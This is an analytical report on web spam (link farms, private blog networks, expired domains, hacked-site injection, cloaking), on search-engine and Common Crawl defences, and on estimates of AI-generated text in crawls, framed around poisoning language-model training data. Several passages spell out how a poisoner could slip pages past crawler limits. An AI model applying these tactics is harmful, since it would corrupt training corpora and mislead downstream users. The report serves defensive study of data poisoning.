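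Farach-Colton, Goldberg and colleagues (2018), in *Improved Distortion and Spam Resistance for PageRank*, proved that a ranking that trusts no page in advance can always be spammed for free. In their argument, a spammer builds an exact copy of the entire web. Links alone cannot show which copy is genuine, so one of them must receive at least half of the total score, and it may be the spammer's. The proof assumes that new pages cost nothing, which is unrealistic because a full copy would require registering another 118 million domains. Such a formula cannot guarantee resistance to link farms, so that resistance depends on what sites and links cost.

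### Private blog networks

When a few good links are worth more than thousands of farm pages, people will sell them. A private blog network is a set of sites that are made to look like independent blogs but whose owner uses them to promote paying customers. Each link usually sits in a post of several hundred words on the customer's subject, which the owner may hire someone to write or generate with software.

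In *Purchased Fame*, Van Goethem, Miramirkhani and colleagues (2019) tested the trade in links. They set up 12 websites, left them untouched for at least four months, and then bought a different package of links for each, at prices from $6 to $86. They tracked the sites' rankings on Google and Bing for the next three months.

On Google, the expensive packages brought no visible improvement, and two of the sites that received them fell. On Bing, however, four sites with packages costing $6 to $59 rose from outside the top 50 to first place for a search. One of the sites that fell on Google came first on Bing. The experiment had no comparison group of sites without purchased links, and the researchers considered 12 packages too few for firm conclusions. Still, four sites rising to first place is hard to attribute to chance.

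The independent site reputation scores that SEO companies sell also rose for sites with expensive packages. For all but one of those sites, the rise in one of these scores disappeared within two months. Buyers may have to keep buying to keep the benefit, which could explain why customers in the study's larger survey had links from an average of 14 network sites.

For that survey, the researchers started with known network sites, identified the customers those sites linked to, and then searched for other sites linking to the same customers. They found 52,777 more websites, and their software classed 3,552 of these as parts of private blog networks. The largest clusters had 540, 460 and 330 sites. Some owners had been careless about hiding the connection between their sites, with 475 domains registered under one email address.

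The researchers identified 12,848 customers. Business was the most common category, at 37.5%, and about 6% of the customers had been involved in something malicious, such as phishing or malware.

The researchers estimated that one provider, SEO Ways, took in roughly $110,000 a month and spent about $6,000 on servers and domains. They estimated that another, Marketing1on1, took in $172,480 a month. The second estimate is weaker because they multiplied the price of the cheapest package by 3,520 "links to new customers". Every package includes at least ten links, so the number of paying customers may have been much smaller.

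In the packages containing only blog-network links, each link cost between 22 cents and $8.43. A poisoner who bought such posts would pay far more than the one cent a page it costs to publish on a new site, and would usually have to accept text written by the provider. In return, the text would appear on a site that other sites already link to. Whether that is worth the money depends on how much links influence which pages a crawler collects. Van Goethem and colleagues measured search rankings, not crawling.

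### Expired domains

A domain's registration lapses if its owner stops paying, but links to it from other sites remain until somebody removes them. Whoever registers the name next inherits those links. *A Survey on Adversarial Information Retrieval on the Web* (2019) adds that lapsed domains also attract spammers because some search engines trust older domains more and former readers may keep visiting.

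Blog-network owners prefer domains that already have links from unrelated sites, according to Van Goethem and colleagues. The researchers likewise put their 12 test sites on recently expired domains and restored the old content from the Internet Archive, partly because search engines may treat an entirely new site differently. Marginalia's operator found link farms that bought expiring domains and pointed them to the farm. Many of AutoBait's sites also used expired domains.

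Indirect evidence suggests that lapsed domains can retain a lot of standing. *BUbiNG* ranked 123-reg-expired.co.uk second among British domains by PageRank, ahead of the BBC. The name suggests a registrar's holding page for customers who had not renewed. Abandoned sites were probably still receiving PageRank and passing it on. Similarly, in Cui and colleagues' 2007 crawl, sedoparking.com, which promotes unused domains filled with advertising links, ranked seventh by PageRank. No such site appeared among *BUbiNG*'s top ten British domains when they were ranked by harmonic centrality instead.

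The search for expired domains that might be worth buying is now partly automated. In *Page Rank in 2025* (Bertasi, 2025), a message to Common Crawl's discussion group, a programmer asked for comments on a project to find them. Nagel replied by pointing him to Common Crawl's link maps and the tools for working with them. He added that spam sites are short-lived, so the signs that identified them one month may fail the next. An expired domain may keep its inherited links while several spammers own it in turn.

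### Space on other people's sites

A publisher without a domain of its own can also put text on a site that already has standing. The commercial way to do this is to rent the space, as buyers of sponsored posts do. Google's spam policies treat outside content as abuse when it appears on a site mainly to exploit that site's ranking.

Many sites let anybody open an account, so much of this space is free. Three of the cheapest packages that Van Goethem and colleagues bought consisted wholly or partly of fake user profiles on existing sites, each with a link to the customer. One offered, for $6, 26 links from .edu and .gov addresses, which are normally reserved for American universities and public bodies. Another, with 74 links from profiles and social media, lowered one of the test site's reputation scores, but the site was still among the four that reached first place on Bing. The researchers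 also cite 2016 work by Liao and others on spammers who hosted pages on cloud services such as Amazon S3 and Google Drive and aimed them at long, unusual search phrases.

Hosting services pose a difficulty for crawlers that rank domains. Common Crawl's 2017 map treated every blog on blogspot.com as part of that single domain, and grouped sites on Amazon's cloud under amazonaws.com. A new blog therefore shares the score of the whole service. These services score very highly. For example, wordpress.com, which hosts blogs for anyone who signs up, ranked seventh by harmonic centrality in *BUbiNG*'s 2015 crawl. The shared score helps a new blog only partly, because the blog still competes with millions of others for the limited number of pages a crawler will take from that domain.

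Some spammers break into sites and add their own text or links. They use the standing the owner has earned and the hosting the owner pays for, and the owner may not know the extra text exists. Van Goethem and colleagues contrast this with private blog networks, whose operators build their own sites. They cite a study by Leontiadis, Moore and Christin that followed the poisoning of search results for nearly four years. Google's changes to its rankings have since made many older techniques less useful, but text on a hacked site does not have to rank well to end up in a crawl. A crawler that visits a university's website because thousands of other sites link to it will copy an injected paragraph along with the rest of the page.

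### Cloaking

Cloaking can hide such text from the people most likely to report it. A crawler normally sends its name when it requests a page, and a cloaking server uses that name or another sign to choose which version to send. The owner of a hacked site might see a normal page while a crawler receives several paragraphs of advertising. Companies such as OpenAI use differently named crawlers for training and for search, so a server could in principle send each a different version.

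Cloaking also makes spam harder to count. Cui and colleagues judged domains by opening them in a browser, and they acknowledge that this often makes cloaking and hidden links difficult to spot. Their totals of one or two spam domains in a thousand may therefore be too low, but the comparison with PageRank should hold unless cloaked sites did better under one score than the other.

A site can get much the same result by changing its content over time. Van Goethem and colleagues watched blog networks for 35 days and saw them add links to 25,271 customer domains. Of these, 1,081 were harmless when the links appeared but began to serve malicious content an average of 138 days later. Some may have been honest sites that attackers broke into, but the researchers interpreted the delay as deliberate.

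## How search engines detect spam, and how long it takes

Search engines have spent more than twenty years looking for text and links that spammers want to hide. Between 2004 and 2006, researchers at Microsoft, Yahoo and several universities published detection methods and measurements of how well they worked. Google has published much less about its current software, but its announcements show when it responded to content farms, link farms and machine-written pages.

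Any detector can miss a spam page or flag a legitimate one. A stricter setting catches more spam but also flags more legitimate pages, so a detection rate means little without the share of legitimate pages wrongly flagged.

### Statistics of page text

Spam text in the early 2000s was often odd in ways that a program could count. In *Detecting Spam Web Pages through Content Analysis* (2006), Ntoulas, Najork and colleagues looked for these oddities in 105 million pages that Microsoft's MSN Search had crawled in August 2004. They judged a random sample of 17,168 English-language pages by hand and found that 2,364 (13.8%) were spam. The crawler already avoided some spam, so the true share on the web was probably higher. About 70% of the sampled .biz pages were spam, but none of the .edu pages were.

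Spammers stuffed page titles with search terms, so a page with a title of 24 words or more was more likely to be spam than not. They also ran words together, as in "freemp3", to reach people who left out the space when searching. This raised the average word length on their pages.

The best single signal was how much a page could be compressed. Compression software replaces a repeated passage with a short reference to the first copy, so a page that repeats phrases shrinks more than ordinary prose. A typical page in the collection shrank to about half its size. Of the sampled pages that shrank to a quarter of their size or less, 70% were spam.

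Another group of signals measured how ordinary the wording was. The researchers counted how often each run of a few words occurred in the whole collection, and from those counts calculated how probable each page's text was. Spam was more common at both ends of the scale. Pages that repeated stock phrases had unusually probable text, and pages made of random dictionary words had unusually improbable text.

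Each signal was weak on its own. Compression caught only 660 of the spam pages (27.9%) and flagged 364 legitimate ones. The researchers therefore trained a decision tree, a classifier that applies a series of yes-or-no tests to each page, on all the signals together. Their best version combined ten trees, with later trees trained to focus on the pages that earlier ones had misclassified. It caught 86.2% of the spam and flagged 199 of the 14,804 legitimate pages, or 1.3%.

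Those rates apply to the spam of 2004. A language model's article on carpet stains has a normal title, words of normal length and little repetition, so most of these signals would probably miss it.

### Trust that spreads from vetted sites

Honest sites seldom link to spam. Gyöngyi, Garcia-Molina and Pedersen (2004), in *Combating Web Spam with TrustRank*, used this tendency to spread the judgement of a human expert from a few sites to millions. TrustRank works like PageRank, except that the imaginary reader's random jumps always lead to a vetted site:

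trust of site i = (1 − d) × s + d × (sum, over each site j that links to i, of trust of j ÷ number of links on j)

Here s is 1 divided by the number of vetted sites if site i is vetted, and 0 otherwise. As in PageRank, d is 0.85. Trust shrinks with each link it passes through, and a site that links to many others passes little trust to each.

The researchers tested the method on 31 million sites from the search engine AltaVista. To choose the vetted sites, they ran PageRank backwards, which picks out sites whose links lead to many others. They took the top 25,000, kept the 7,900 or so that appeared in a major web directory, and examined 1,250 by hand. Only 178 passed. The researchers required each to have a clearly identifiable organisation in control of its contents, such as a government body, a university or a company, because they wanted sites that were unlikely to decline in quality.

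They then judged a separate sample, chosen to include many high-ranking sites, and found 613 good sites and 135 spam sites. The sites with the highest trust scores included almost no spam, whereas nearly 20% of the sites in the second-highest PageRank group were spam. The method worked less well further down the ranking. At one middling threshold, 55% of the good sites passed, and 86% of the sites that passed were good, compared with 82% of the whole sample. By those figures, about 55 of the 135 spam sites also passed.

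More than 13 million of AltaVista's sites had no incoming links. TrustRank gives all of these a score of zero, so its scores don't distinguish new spam sites from new honest ones. But a spammer who buys an expired domain inherits its links and the trust that comes with them.

The method also needs someone to vet the trusted sites. Cui and colleagues tried generating the lists automatically instead. This version kept spam out of the top ranks better than PageRank did, but much worse than their simple count of domains two links away.

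### Suspicious patterns of links

*Identifying Link Farm Spam Pages* (Wu and Davison, 2005) describes a program that finds groups of sites that exchange links. The program flags a page if at least three other domains both link to it and receive links from it. It then flags any page with at least three links to flagged pages, and repeats this step until it finds no more. The flagged pages stay in the search engine's index, but the ranking ignores links between them. Wu and Davison thought it wrong to penalize the pages themselves, because companies often link their own websites together for legitimate reasons.

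They tested the program on 20 million pages from the Swiss search engine search.ch, which had its own blacklist of 732 spam sites. The program found 730 of them, but it flagged 70,401 domains in total, or 22% of those in the data. When the researchers checked the 52 flagged domains with the highest PageRank scores, almost all were good sites. One was the Swiss federal government's site, which exchanges links with the national library and other public bodies.

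A spammer who knows the rule can avoid it. In the basic link farm described earlier, each farm page exchanges links only with the target, so if the farm pages are on separate domains, the program flags the target but not the farm pages. The target keeps its full score because only links between flagged pages lose their effect. Private blog networks can also escape if their customers do not link back.

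### SpamBrain

Google launched its current system, SpamBrain, in 2018. It is a learned classifier, and Google has trained it to recognise sites that buy links as well as sites created to sell them. It also checks pages as Google's crawler fetches them, so some spam never enters the index. Google does not publish the system's inputs or error rates.

Google's public figures on spam detection are mostly growth rates. Google (2022) reported that SpamBrain identified nearly six times as many spam sites in 2021 as in 2020. In 2022, it identified five times as many as in 2021 and 200 times as many as when it launched (Google, 2023). These increases could mean that SpamBrain improved, that spammers built more sites, or both.

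Google also repeatedly reports how much of what searchers visit is spam. Google's *This year in Search Spam* (2019) put the share at well under 1% of the results that users visited in 2018. In 2022, more than 99% of visits from its search results were free of spam. The rate hardly changed while the number of detected sites grew enormously, which suggests that the ranking protects searchers well from whatever Google recognises as spam. The rate doesn't measure how much spam is on the web, because people rarely click on results that Google ranks far down the list.

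Outsiders have tried to work out which signals SpamBrain uses. Harry Clarkson-Bennett, SEO director of the Telegraph newspaper, sorted about 115 references to spam in leaked Google documentation into categories for Search Engine Journal's *Why Google's Spam Problem Is Getting Worse*. The largest group concerned anchor text, the clickable words in a link. He calls his categories flawed, and the number of references to a signal does not show how heavily Google relies on it.

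| Method | What it examines | Published results |
|---|---|---|
| Ntoulas and colleagues' classifier | The text and code of one page | Catches 86.2% of spam; flags 1.3% of honest pages |
| TrustRank, middling threshold | Links leading from 178 vetted sites | Passes 55% of good sites and about 40% of spam sites |
| Wu and Davison's program | Links exchanged between domains | Finds 730 of 732 blacklisted sites; flags 22% of all domains |
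| SpamBrain | Not published | More than 99% of visits free of spam; no error rates |

The samples differ, so the rows do not rank the methods against each other.

### Panda and Penguin

Google's main response to content farms was Panda, a change to its rankings in February 2011 that pushed down sites with large amounts of thin or copied text. Google said the change noticeably affected 11.8% of searches in the United States. By then, Demand Media had been publishing thousands of items a day for more than a year.

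eHow escaped the first round. In April 2011 Google extended Panda to all English-language searches, and Sistrix, a German company that tracks rankings, estimated that eHow had lost about two thirds of its visibility. Demand Media replied that such estimates greatly overstated its losses. It nevertheless removed many older articles from eHow. The company later spun off its domain-name business and renamed itself Leaf Group. It sold for about $323 million in 2021, far below the press estimates of ten years earlier. Google's changes were not the only cause of that decline, but the business depended on search traffic.

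In 2005 Wu and Davison ran 140 searches on Yahoo and found that about 9% returned at least one page in the top ten that their rules classed as link-farm spam. Seven years later, in April 2012, Google introduced Penguin, a large public measure aimed mainly at bought and exchanged links, and estimated that it would affect about 3.1% of English-language searches. Search engines had acted against link farms before 2012, so seven years is not how long they took to first respond.

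For several years Google used Penguin to reassess sites only occasionally. A site that lost rank in October 2014 and then got rid of its bad links had to wait until September 2016 to be reassessed. After that, Google reassessed sites continuously and mostly ignored bad links instead of demoting the sites they pointed to.

The trade in links survived Google's measures against it. The link packages that Van Goethem and colleagues bought for their 2019 study worked better on Bing than on Google, so the measures seem to have made links harder to sell to anyone who cares only about Google.

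### How long poisoned results stay up

A search engine can drop a page from its results much faster than anyone takes the page offline. In *Cloak and Dagger*, Wang, Savage and Voelker (2011) followed cloaked search results for more than five months and found that spammers could expect to keep a cloaked page in popular search engines' results for several days, while the pages themselves stayed online longer.

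Hacked sites can carry a spammer's text or links for weeks. Leontiadis, Moore and Christin (2014), in *A Nearly Four-Year Longitudinal Study of Search-Engine Poisoning*, examined more than 5 million search results, mostly related to medicines. In the attacks they studied, criminals broke into well-ranked sites and redirected visitors from search engines to unlicensed pharmacies. The share of results affected rose from around 30% in late 2010 to nearly 60% in late 2012, despite search engines' efforts to stop the attacks. The median time site owners took to clean up an infection fell from about 30 days in 2010 to about 15 days by late 2013, but the number of separate infections grew considerably over the same period.

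The chance that a crawler fetches a page while it is infected depends on how long the infection lasts and how often the crawler visits. Suppose a crawler visits a hacked page once a month, at a random moment. It will almost certainly fetch the page during an infection that lasts 30 days, and has about an even chance of doing so if the infection lasts 15 days. Halving the clean-up time therefore halves the chance that each infection is crawled, but twice as many infections would cancel the gain.

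Commercial spam that breaks no law can last much longer. For *Is Google Getting Worse?*, Bevendorff and colleagues (2024) repeated 7,392 searches for product reviews on Google, Bing and DuckDuckGo for a year. Most of the results used affiliate links, although only a small share of product reviews on the web do. Pages with more affiliate links tended to have simpler text.

Google's ranking updates during that year noticeably reduced affiliate spam, but most of the effects were short-lived. Its results had still improved somewhat by the end, although text quality declined on all three search engines. Google objected that product reviews are a narrow part of search. Spam is also especially profitable there, so the findings probably overstate how much spam an ordinary searcher meets. But these searches are a reasonable test of what determined publishers can achieve.

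### The rules of March 2024

ChatGPT, released in November 2022, made fluent text almost free to produce. Google already had a rule against automatically generated spam, and confirmed in early 2023 that it covered AI text written mainly to manipulate rankings. In March 2024, about 16 months after ChatGPT's release, Google replaced that rule with the one on scaled content abuse. It no longer had to prove that a machine had written a page, which was becoming difficult.

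Two other rules came with it. The site reputation rule forbids outside content that exploits an established site's rank. The other forbids buying an expired domain mainly to profit from its past reputation. Van Goethem and colleagues described this practice among blog networks in 2019, so the explicit rule came at least five years after the tactic was in regular use.

Google gave publishers two months to comply with the site reputation rule. According to Search Engine Roundtable's *Search & Web SEO Spam*, which lists industry news by date, enforcement began on the night of 6 May 2024. A few days earlier, this ranking rule had already led Forbes to take down its entire coupon directory, and visitors were getting a notice that the pages were permanently gone.

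Google had expected the March changes, which included a major revision of its ranking software, to reduce low-quality, unoriginal content in its results by 40%, and later put the reduction at 45%. It has not explained how it measured this, and outsiders cannot check the figure.

Some of the banned tactics soon returned or had never stopped. At the end of 2025 Clarkson-Bennett wrote that more expired domains were reaching the top of Google's results than at any time he could remember. His example was a former London road-safety website that a new owner had turned into a single page recommending betting sites. He explained that spammers treat such sites as short-term investments and spread the risk over a network of blogs so that one penalty does not end the business.

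His article is one practitioner's opinion, and he works for a publisher that competes for the same rankings. But other evidence supports his view. The AutoBait network used expired domains heavily, and Manach's list of AI-generated French news sites grew fastest after the rule on scaled content took effect.

### Spam updates in 2025 and 2026

Google's spam software runs all the time. When the company makes a notable improvement, it announces a spam update, which can take from hours to weeks to reach all its results. *Google's spam update ends after nearly 14 days; violating sites risk demotion* (Rijo, 2026) gives the dates of the five most recent updates. The last column of the table shows the time between them.

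| Spam update | Start | Time to complete | Days since the previous update ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | 26 August 2025 | 27 days | — |
| March 2026 | 24 March 2026 | 19.5 hours | 183 |
| June 2026 | 24 June 2026 | About 2 days | 91 |
| August 2026 | 18 August 2026 | About 3 days | 53 |
| September 2026 | 24 September 2026 | Nearly 14 days | 34 |

The gaps between updates became much shorter. A spammer who found a weakness just after the August 2025 update finished could have used it for six months before the next update began. A year later, the gap was about five weeks. Four updates are too few to establish a trend, and Google may close some weaknesses without announcing it.

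How long an update takes is a poor measure of its effect. Google called the September 2026 update normal and did not explain why it took as long as it did. It also did not say which sites lost rank or how many searches changed, so there is no published figure to compare with the percentages for Panda and Penguin.

Recovery takes longer than any of these updates. A site that loses rank in a core update, a broad revision of the ranking software, needs three to six months to recover, whereas Google discovers a new page in about 20 hours. Both figures come from timing data that Google presented in Barcelona (Rijo, 2026, *Google says new pages take about 20 hours to be found*). A spammer with one valuable site has reason to fear losing rank for that long, but an operator with thousands of cheap sites can abandon the ones that Google catches, and may leave them online.

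### Demotion and removal

A search engine can rank a page lower or leave it out of its results, but the page stays on its owner's server until the owner or the hosting company deletes it. People and crawlers with the address can still open it.

A dispute in Europe shows that a page's visibility in search can change while the page stays on the web. Google's reviewers had been manually demoting news sites for breaking its site reputation rule, and publishers complained that this punished ordinary sponsored sections and affiliate reviews. In November 2025 the European Commission opened a case under the Digital Markets Act, which allows fines of up to 10% of a company's worldwide turnover. Google responded by ending these demotions for searchers in the EU, Iceland, Norway and Liechtenstein from 30 August 2026, according to *Google stops demoting EU publishers under its spam policy from Sunday*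 (Stanciuc, 2026).

Google still applies search penalties under its site reputation policy outside the European Economic Area (EEA). The same page can therefore rank in Berlin but be missing from search results in Boston, according to *Google drops EEA search penalties under site reputation policy August 30* (Rijo, 2026). A crawler would receive the same file in either city.

Gyöngyi and colleagues wrote in 2004 that search engines stopped crawling a page once they identified it as spam. That protects only the search engine's own collection. Google does not publish the list of sites it has demoted or refused to index, so Common Crawl and other outside crawlers have to find the same spam themselves. A company that runs both a search engine and a language model could use its private list to clean its training data, but outsiders cannot see whether any company does so thoroughly.

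### What a corpus builder can borrow

Anyone who prepares training data can use the published methods. Text statistics require only the page itself, and Common Crawl publishes the link data that methods like TrustRank start from. But two of a search engine's most useful resources are much harder to obtain.

If people click on a search result and come straight back, the page may have disappointed them, even if its text looks fine. Cui and colleagues note that only the large commercial search engines can collect clicks at a sufficient scale to use this signal. Outside researchers also lack a current supply of labelled spam. A standard research collection from 2007 covers 114,000 sites on British domains, 222 of them labelled as spam. Cui and colleagues doubted that it would help much with a larger or later crawl, and it long predates machine-written articles.

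Crawler operators also have little reason to examine small sites closely. Cui and colleagues wanted to keep spam domains from using up the crawler's capacity, so they concentrated on the domains that would receive the largest page limits. A spam site limited to ten pages a day or a week does the crawler no harm, so they were willing to download it at the same rate as an obscure personal page and let a later classifier decide whether it was spam. A poisoner who needs a modest number of documents in a crawl may be safer using a small, obscure site than building a large link farm.

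A corpus builder can use a much stricter spam filter than a search engine can. When a search engine mistakes honest pages for spam, it faces complaints, lost readers and, in Europe, an investigation. Few site owners will ever know that a training corpus left them out, and many would be glad of it.

Suppose that 13.8% of the 2.17 billion pages in Common Crawl's September 2026 crawl were spam, and that the 2006 classifier worked as well on them as it did on pages from 2004. It would discard about 25 million legitimate pages, which a developer would hardly miss, and let through about 41 million spam pages. A stricter setting would let through less spam but discard more legitimate pages, and the developer could make it much stricter before running short of text.

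A corpus builder also has more time than a search engine, which has to judge a new page within hours or days. A developer who trains on a crawl from last year can first check its domains against the sites that NewsGuard, Manach and others have exposed since. This check doesn't help with a quiet site that never tried to attract readers, because the people who expose content farms usually find them through their traffic, advertising or Google rank.

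Search engines and AI developers differ most in how easily they can correct a mistake. When Google discovers that it has ranked a spam site too high, it can demote the site. A developer who discovers the same site in a finished corpus can delete it from the next version, but the current model has already learned from it. To undo that, the developer has to retrain the model without the text or train it further to counteract the text's effect. Either way, the developer first has to know what the text taught the model, and has no clicks or complaints from searchers to help identify the page responsible.

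## How much mass-produced text web crawls collect

A developer can only filter pages that a crawler has fetched. Since 2008, Common Crawl has used three different methods to choose which addresses to visit.

### How Common Crawl chooses pages

From 2008 to 2012 Common Crawl ran its own crawler, ranked pages by a version of PageRank, and did not filter out spam. Common Crawl's *Answers to Recent Community Questions* (2011) says the organisation left spam in because people who build spam filters need spam to work with, and because it lacked the resources to check a filter's mistakes.

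From 2013 Common Crawl relied on donated lists. The search engine blekko supplied rankings and other data on 140 million sites and 22 billion pages, which Common Crawl hoped would help it avoid spam and the effects of excessive SEO, according to Nagel's slides. The SEO company Moz added 300 million addresses in May 2016. That September, in the discussion group thread *how complete is CommonCrawl?* (Portabella, 2016), Nagel explained that the crawler did not follow links itself. It drew each month's pages from about 7 billion addresses, mostly donated, that "should be free from duplicates and spam". Two years later another member of the group ran some of the archive's addresses through a malware checker and found malicious ones. Nagel replied that Common Crawl did not have the resources to check them all, and that its archives had always contained a small amount of such material.

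The donations became too irregular to supply the crawler, and since 2017 it has found most of its own pages. In the set-up Nagel described in 2023, it took about 4 billion links from the previous crawl and another 4 billion addresses from 20 million sitemaps. A one-day crawl starting from 40 million home pages added about 1.5 billion new links. Publishers write their own sitemaps, so a content farm can list pages that nobody links to. However, the crawler only sometimes reads the sitemaps of low-ranked domains. Common Crawl still accepts donated domains as starting points, to improve its coverage of neglected languages and communities. The Qatar Computing Research Institute gave it 30,000 domains from the Arabic-speaking world.

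The crawler limits how many of a domain's addresses it will consider. The limit depends on the domain's harmonic centrality, the score based on how few link steps separate other sites from it. In 2022 the limit for the best-linked domains was 35 million addresses. For a domain that ranked below 64 millionth, or that the crawler had never seen, it was 1,000, with no more than 800 on one host name. The crawler would therefore have skipped at least 9,000 of 10,000 pages on a new domain. A publisher could have kept all 10,000 within the limits by spreading them over ten new domains with two host names each.

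Nagel described the next step in *Questions about using Common Crawl for another Hugging Face project* (Thrush, 2022). The crawler gives each address a number, starting from its link score. It adds a little for every day since it last fetched the page, and more if it has never fetched it. It subtracts a little for every day since it last saw a link to the page, and a further amount if the page was missing or unchanged on the last visit. It then takes each domain's addresses in order, highest number first, until it reaches the domain's limit. The bonus for unfetched pages helps anyone who publishes in bulk, because every new page starts with it.

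The crawler also estimates how quickly each page changes, and returns less and less often to pages that stay the same (Common Crawl, July 2026). One month's crawl therefore understates how much of a site the archive holds. An article that never changes may appear in one crawl and not again for many months, so a developer who trains on only the latest crawl could miss it.

### Spam in earlier crawls

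In the 2004 Microsoft crawl that Ntoulas and colleagues sampled, 13.8% of English-language pages were spam. The link-spam cluster in Common Crawl's October 2017 crawl made up 1.5% of pages. Ntoulas and colleagues looked for every kind of spam by hand, whereas Common Crawl counted only pages on domains it had tied to link farms, so the lower figure doesn't show that spam declined.

The 2017 count gives a better estimate of a spam domain's chance of being in a crawl, which was nearly as high as any other domain's. The October crawl included pages from about 70,000 of the 300,000 spam domains that Nagel identified, or 23%, and from 26 million of the 93 million domains on Common Crawl's whole map, or 28%. The spam domains that got in supplied about 800 pages each, compared with an average of 138 for all crawled domains. The crawler appears to have resisted spam better when measured by host names,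 because the 300,000 spam domains owned about 44% of those on the map but supplied only a small share of the crawled pages.

Common Crawl then began to penalise pages from the domains it had identified and limited the number of host names it would visit on each domain. It also looks for domains with a low link score but a very large number of host names or outgoing links. One domain on Nagel's 2021 list of suspects, 6suqmv2.site, had almost a million host names and ranked about 34 millionth by harmonic centrality. Blogspot.com was not flagged because it ranked 24th, even though it had more than 5 million host names. Once the engineers have found part of a cluster, they can find the rest by looking for domains that link closely to one another.

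These rules catch clusters that waste the crawler's time. A domain with one host name and thirty articles about carpet stains would pass. In November 2025 the crawler fetched pages from 36.8 million registered domains, or 37% of the 100.7 million in the map for September to November, according to *November 2025 Crawl and Web Graphs* (Vaughan, 2025). A working site's chance of being crawled was probably higher, because the map includes domains that Common Crawl has found only through links, and some of those domains may be dead.

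Nagel says in his slides that some spam in the data is acceptable, since spam is part of the web. Common Crawl has also argued that spam should not affect language processing if it makes up a very low percentage of documents. That may be true of ordinary spam, which slightly lowers the average quality of a corpus, but it is less reassuring about text designed to work in small amounts.

### Marketers and the crawler's link scores

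Stephen Burns wrote Common Crawl's January 2026 account of marketers' interest in its link scores. He works for Common Crawl and also in SEO at the software company Intuit. The account centres on Metehan Yesilyurt, a consultant who built a free tool for looking up a domain's scores. The tool covers about 18 million domains over five periods between 2023 and 2025. Users can compare ten domains at once and see whether their efforts to gain links have raised a domain's rank.

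Burns argues that Common Crawl's crawler visits domains with high harmonic centrality more often, so they appear in more monthly archives and take up more of the training data. Common Crawl is a reliable source on how often its crawler visits a domain, but developers decide how to process the pages it collects. Deduplication may reduce ten copies of a page to one, so a well-linked domain's higher limit on distinct pages probably matters more than frequent visits to the same pages.

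Evidence that the scores affect chatbots is thin. Burns notes that Facebook, Google, YouTube and Wikipedia have some of the highest scores and are also among the sites that language models cite most. But Facebook largely blocks the crawler, so the archive can't contain much of its text despite its high score. Burns thinks genuine authority is probably the main reason for the overlap. He also reports an unfinished analysis of more than 2 million citations, in which AI systems cited the top Google result 46–48% of the time and the tenth result about 19–20% of the time. That analysis concerns retrieval, so it provides little evidence about training.

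The idea spread through the trade anyway. In March 2026 Common Crawl added its own lookup tool, which covers domains that have reached the top 1,000 (*Web Graph Statistics Gets a Proper Upgrade*, 2026). In June a marketing agency repeated the argument to potential clients in *AI Visibility Starts at Crawl Time* (Libert, 2026).

Common Crawl's full list of site ranks is free to download, so a poisoner can check how Common Crawl ranks a site, in addition to looking up which of the site's pages the crawler has copied.

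### AI text in a quarter of crawled pages

Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, measured how much machine-written text Common Crawl collects, using 5.1 million pages from 71 crawls between January 2019 and August 2026. They counted a page as machine-written if a language model had written it or edited a person's text. They excluded pages with fewer than 500 characters of main text (about 80 English words), which ruled out 42% of everything Common Crawl had captured.

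The researchers sorted the domains in each crawl into six tiers by PageRank, because a simple random sample would have included very few pages from the web's best-connected sites. They took all of the roughly 900 domains in the top tier and drew about 19,000 more from the other five. They sampled pages from each domain and weighted the results to match the whole crawl.

They used two freely available detectors. The open version of Pangram is a classifier trained on examples of human and machine writing. Binoculars, which they ran only on pages containing English, measures how predictable the text is to a pair of language models. Both make mistakes. If p is the true share of machine-written pages, s the share of those that a detector catches, and f the share of human pages that it wrongly flags, then

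share flagged = p × s + (1 − p) × f

p = (share flagged − f)/(s − f)

To estimate the false-positive rate, f, the researchers ran the detectors on 30 crawls from before 2022, when the web had very little machine-written text. Pangram flagged 4.5% of the English-only pages and 28.5% of the pages that mixed English with another language. Without a correction, more than a quarter of the web's bilingual pages would have seemed AI-written before ChatGPT existed. As a check, the researchers ran Pangram's paid version on 20,100 of the old pages, and it flagged only two.

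The researchers tested Pangram on text known to come from language models, and it caught about 72.5% of the fully machine-written English samples. With that detection rate and a false-positive rate of 4.5%, if Pangram flagged 25% of English-only pages, the true machine-written share would be (0.25 − 0.045)/(0.725 − 0.045), or about 30%. The full model makes the same kind of correction but lets the error rates vary with the type of page and accounts for uncertainty in those rates.

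An estimated 24% of the eligible pages in Common Crawl's August 2026 crawl contained AI-generated or AI-edited text. The share had grown by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that. The August crawl captured 2.14 billion pages. If 58% of them had enough text to be eligible, as in the archive as a whole, roughly 300 million contained AI-generated or AI-edited text.

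| Pages in the August 2026 crawl | Share with AI-generated or AI-edited text |
|---|---|
| All eligible pages | 24% |
| On the most linked domains | 11.6% |
| On the least linked domains | 27.5% |
| English only | 32.8% |
| No English | 17.0% |
| .com domains | 29.5% |
| .org domains | 14.6% |
| .edu domains | 6.1% |
| .gov domains | 5.8% |

The gap between the most and least linked domains hardly changed when the researchers adjusted for language, page length and type of domain. The top tier includes Mozilla, Harvard and the Internet Archive. The two lowest tiers contain 99% of domains, mostly small businesses, local organisations and personal sites, and account for 78.8% of the increase in AI text since December 2021. Most of that increase came from greater use of AI on these sites, since their share of the crawl grew only slightly.

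The same two tiers supply 70.5% of all eligible pages because they contain so many domains, even though Common Crawl takes few pages from each (a median of 9 to 28, depending on the sample). A poisoner with dozens of obscure sites therefore has a reasonable chance of getting a modest number of pages into a crawl. Links would help mainly if the poisoner wanted thousands of pages from one site.

Some of these estimates are more reliable than others. Binoculars provided almost no information about real web pages at the setting the researchers used, so the results depend mainly on Pangram. Pangram detected only 36.3% of machine-written samples in languages other than English, and those samples came from models of about 2023. At that rate, if 17% of pages were machine-written, Pangram would flag only about 6% of all pages, and a small error in the rate would change the estimate considerably. Pangram's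 developer gave the researchers free use of its paid service but had no say in the study.

AI text may also make up a larger share of the crawl than of the web. Common Crawl requests the English versions of sites and runs from a data centre in Virginia. Nagel lists both among the reasons English may be overrepresented, and English pages are the most likely to contain AI text.

For training, the share of words matters more than the share of pages. AI text appeared on 30.2% of pages with at least 300 words, but on 15.2% of those with fewer than 150. Longer pages contribute more words, so the machine-written share of words may exceed 24%. However, some pages the study counted contain only a little AI editing. The researchers also assumed that detectors catch AI text equally well at all lengths, but detectors tend to miss more of it in short texts.

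### Sites that are mostly machine-written

*DeGenTWeb* (He and Govindan, 2026) looked for whole sites of informative prose, such as news, guides and product descriptions, that language models had mostly written. A count of individual pages would group a plumber who used a chatbot to improve one paragraph with an operator who generated 10,000 articles.

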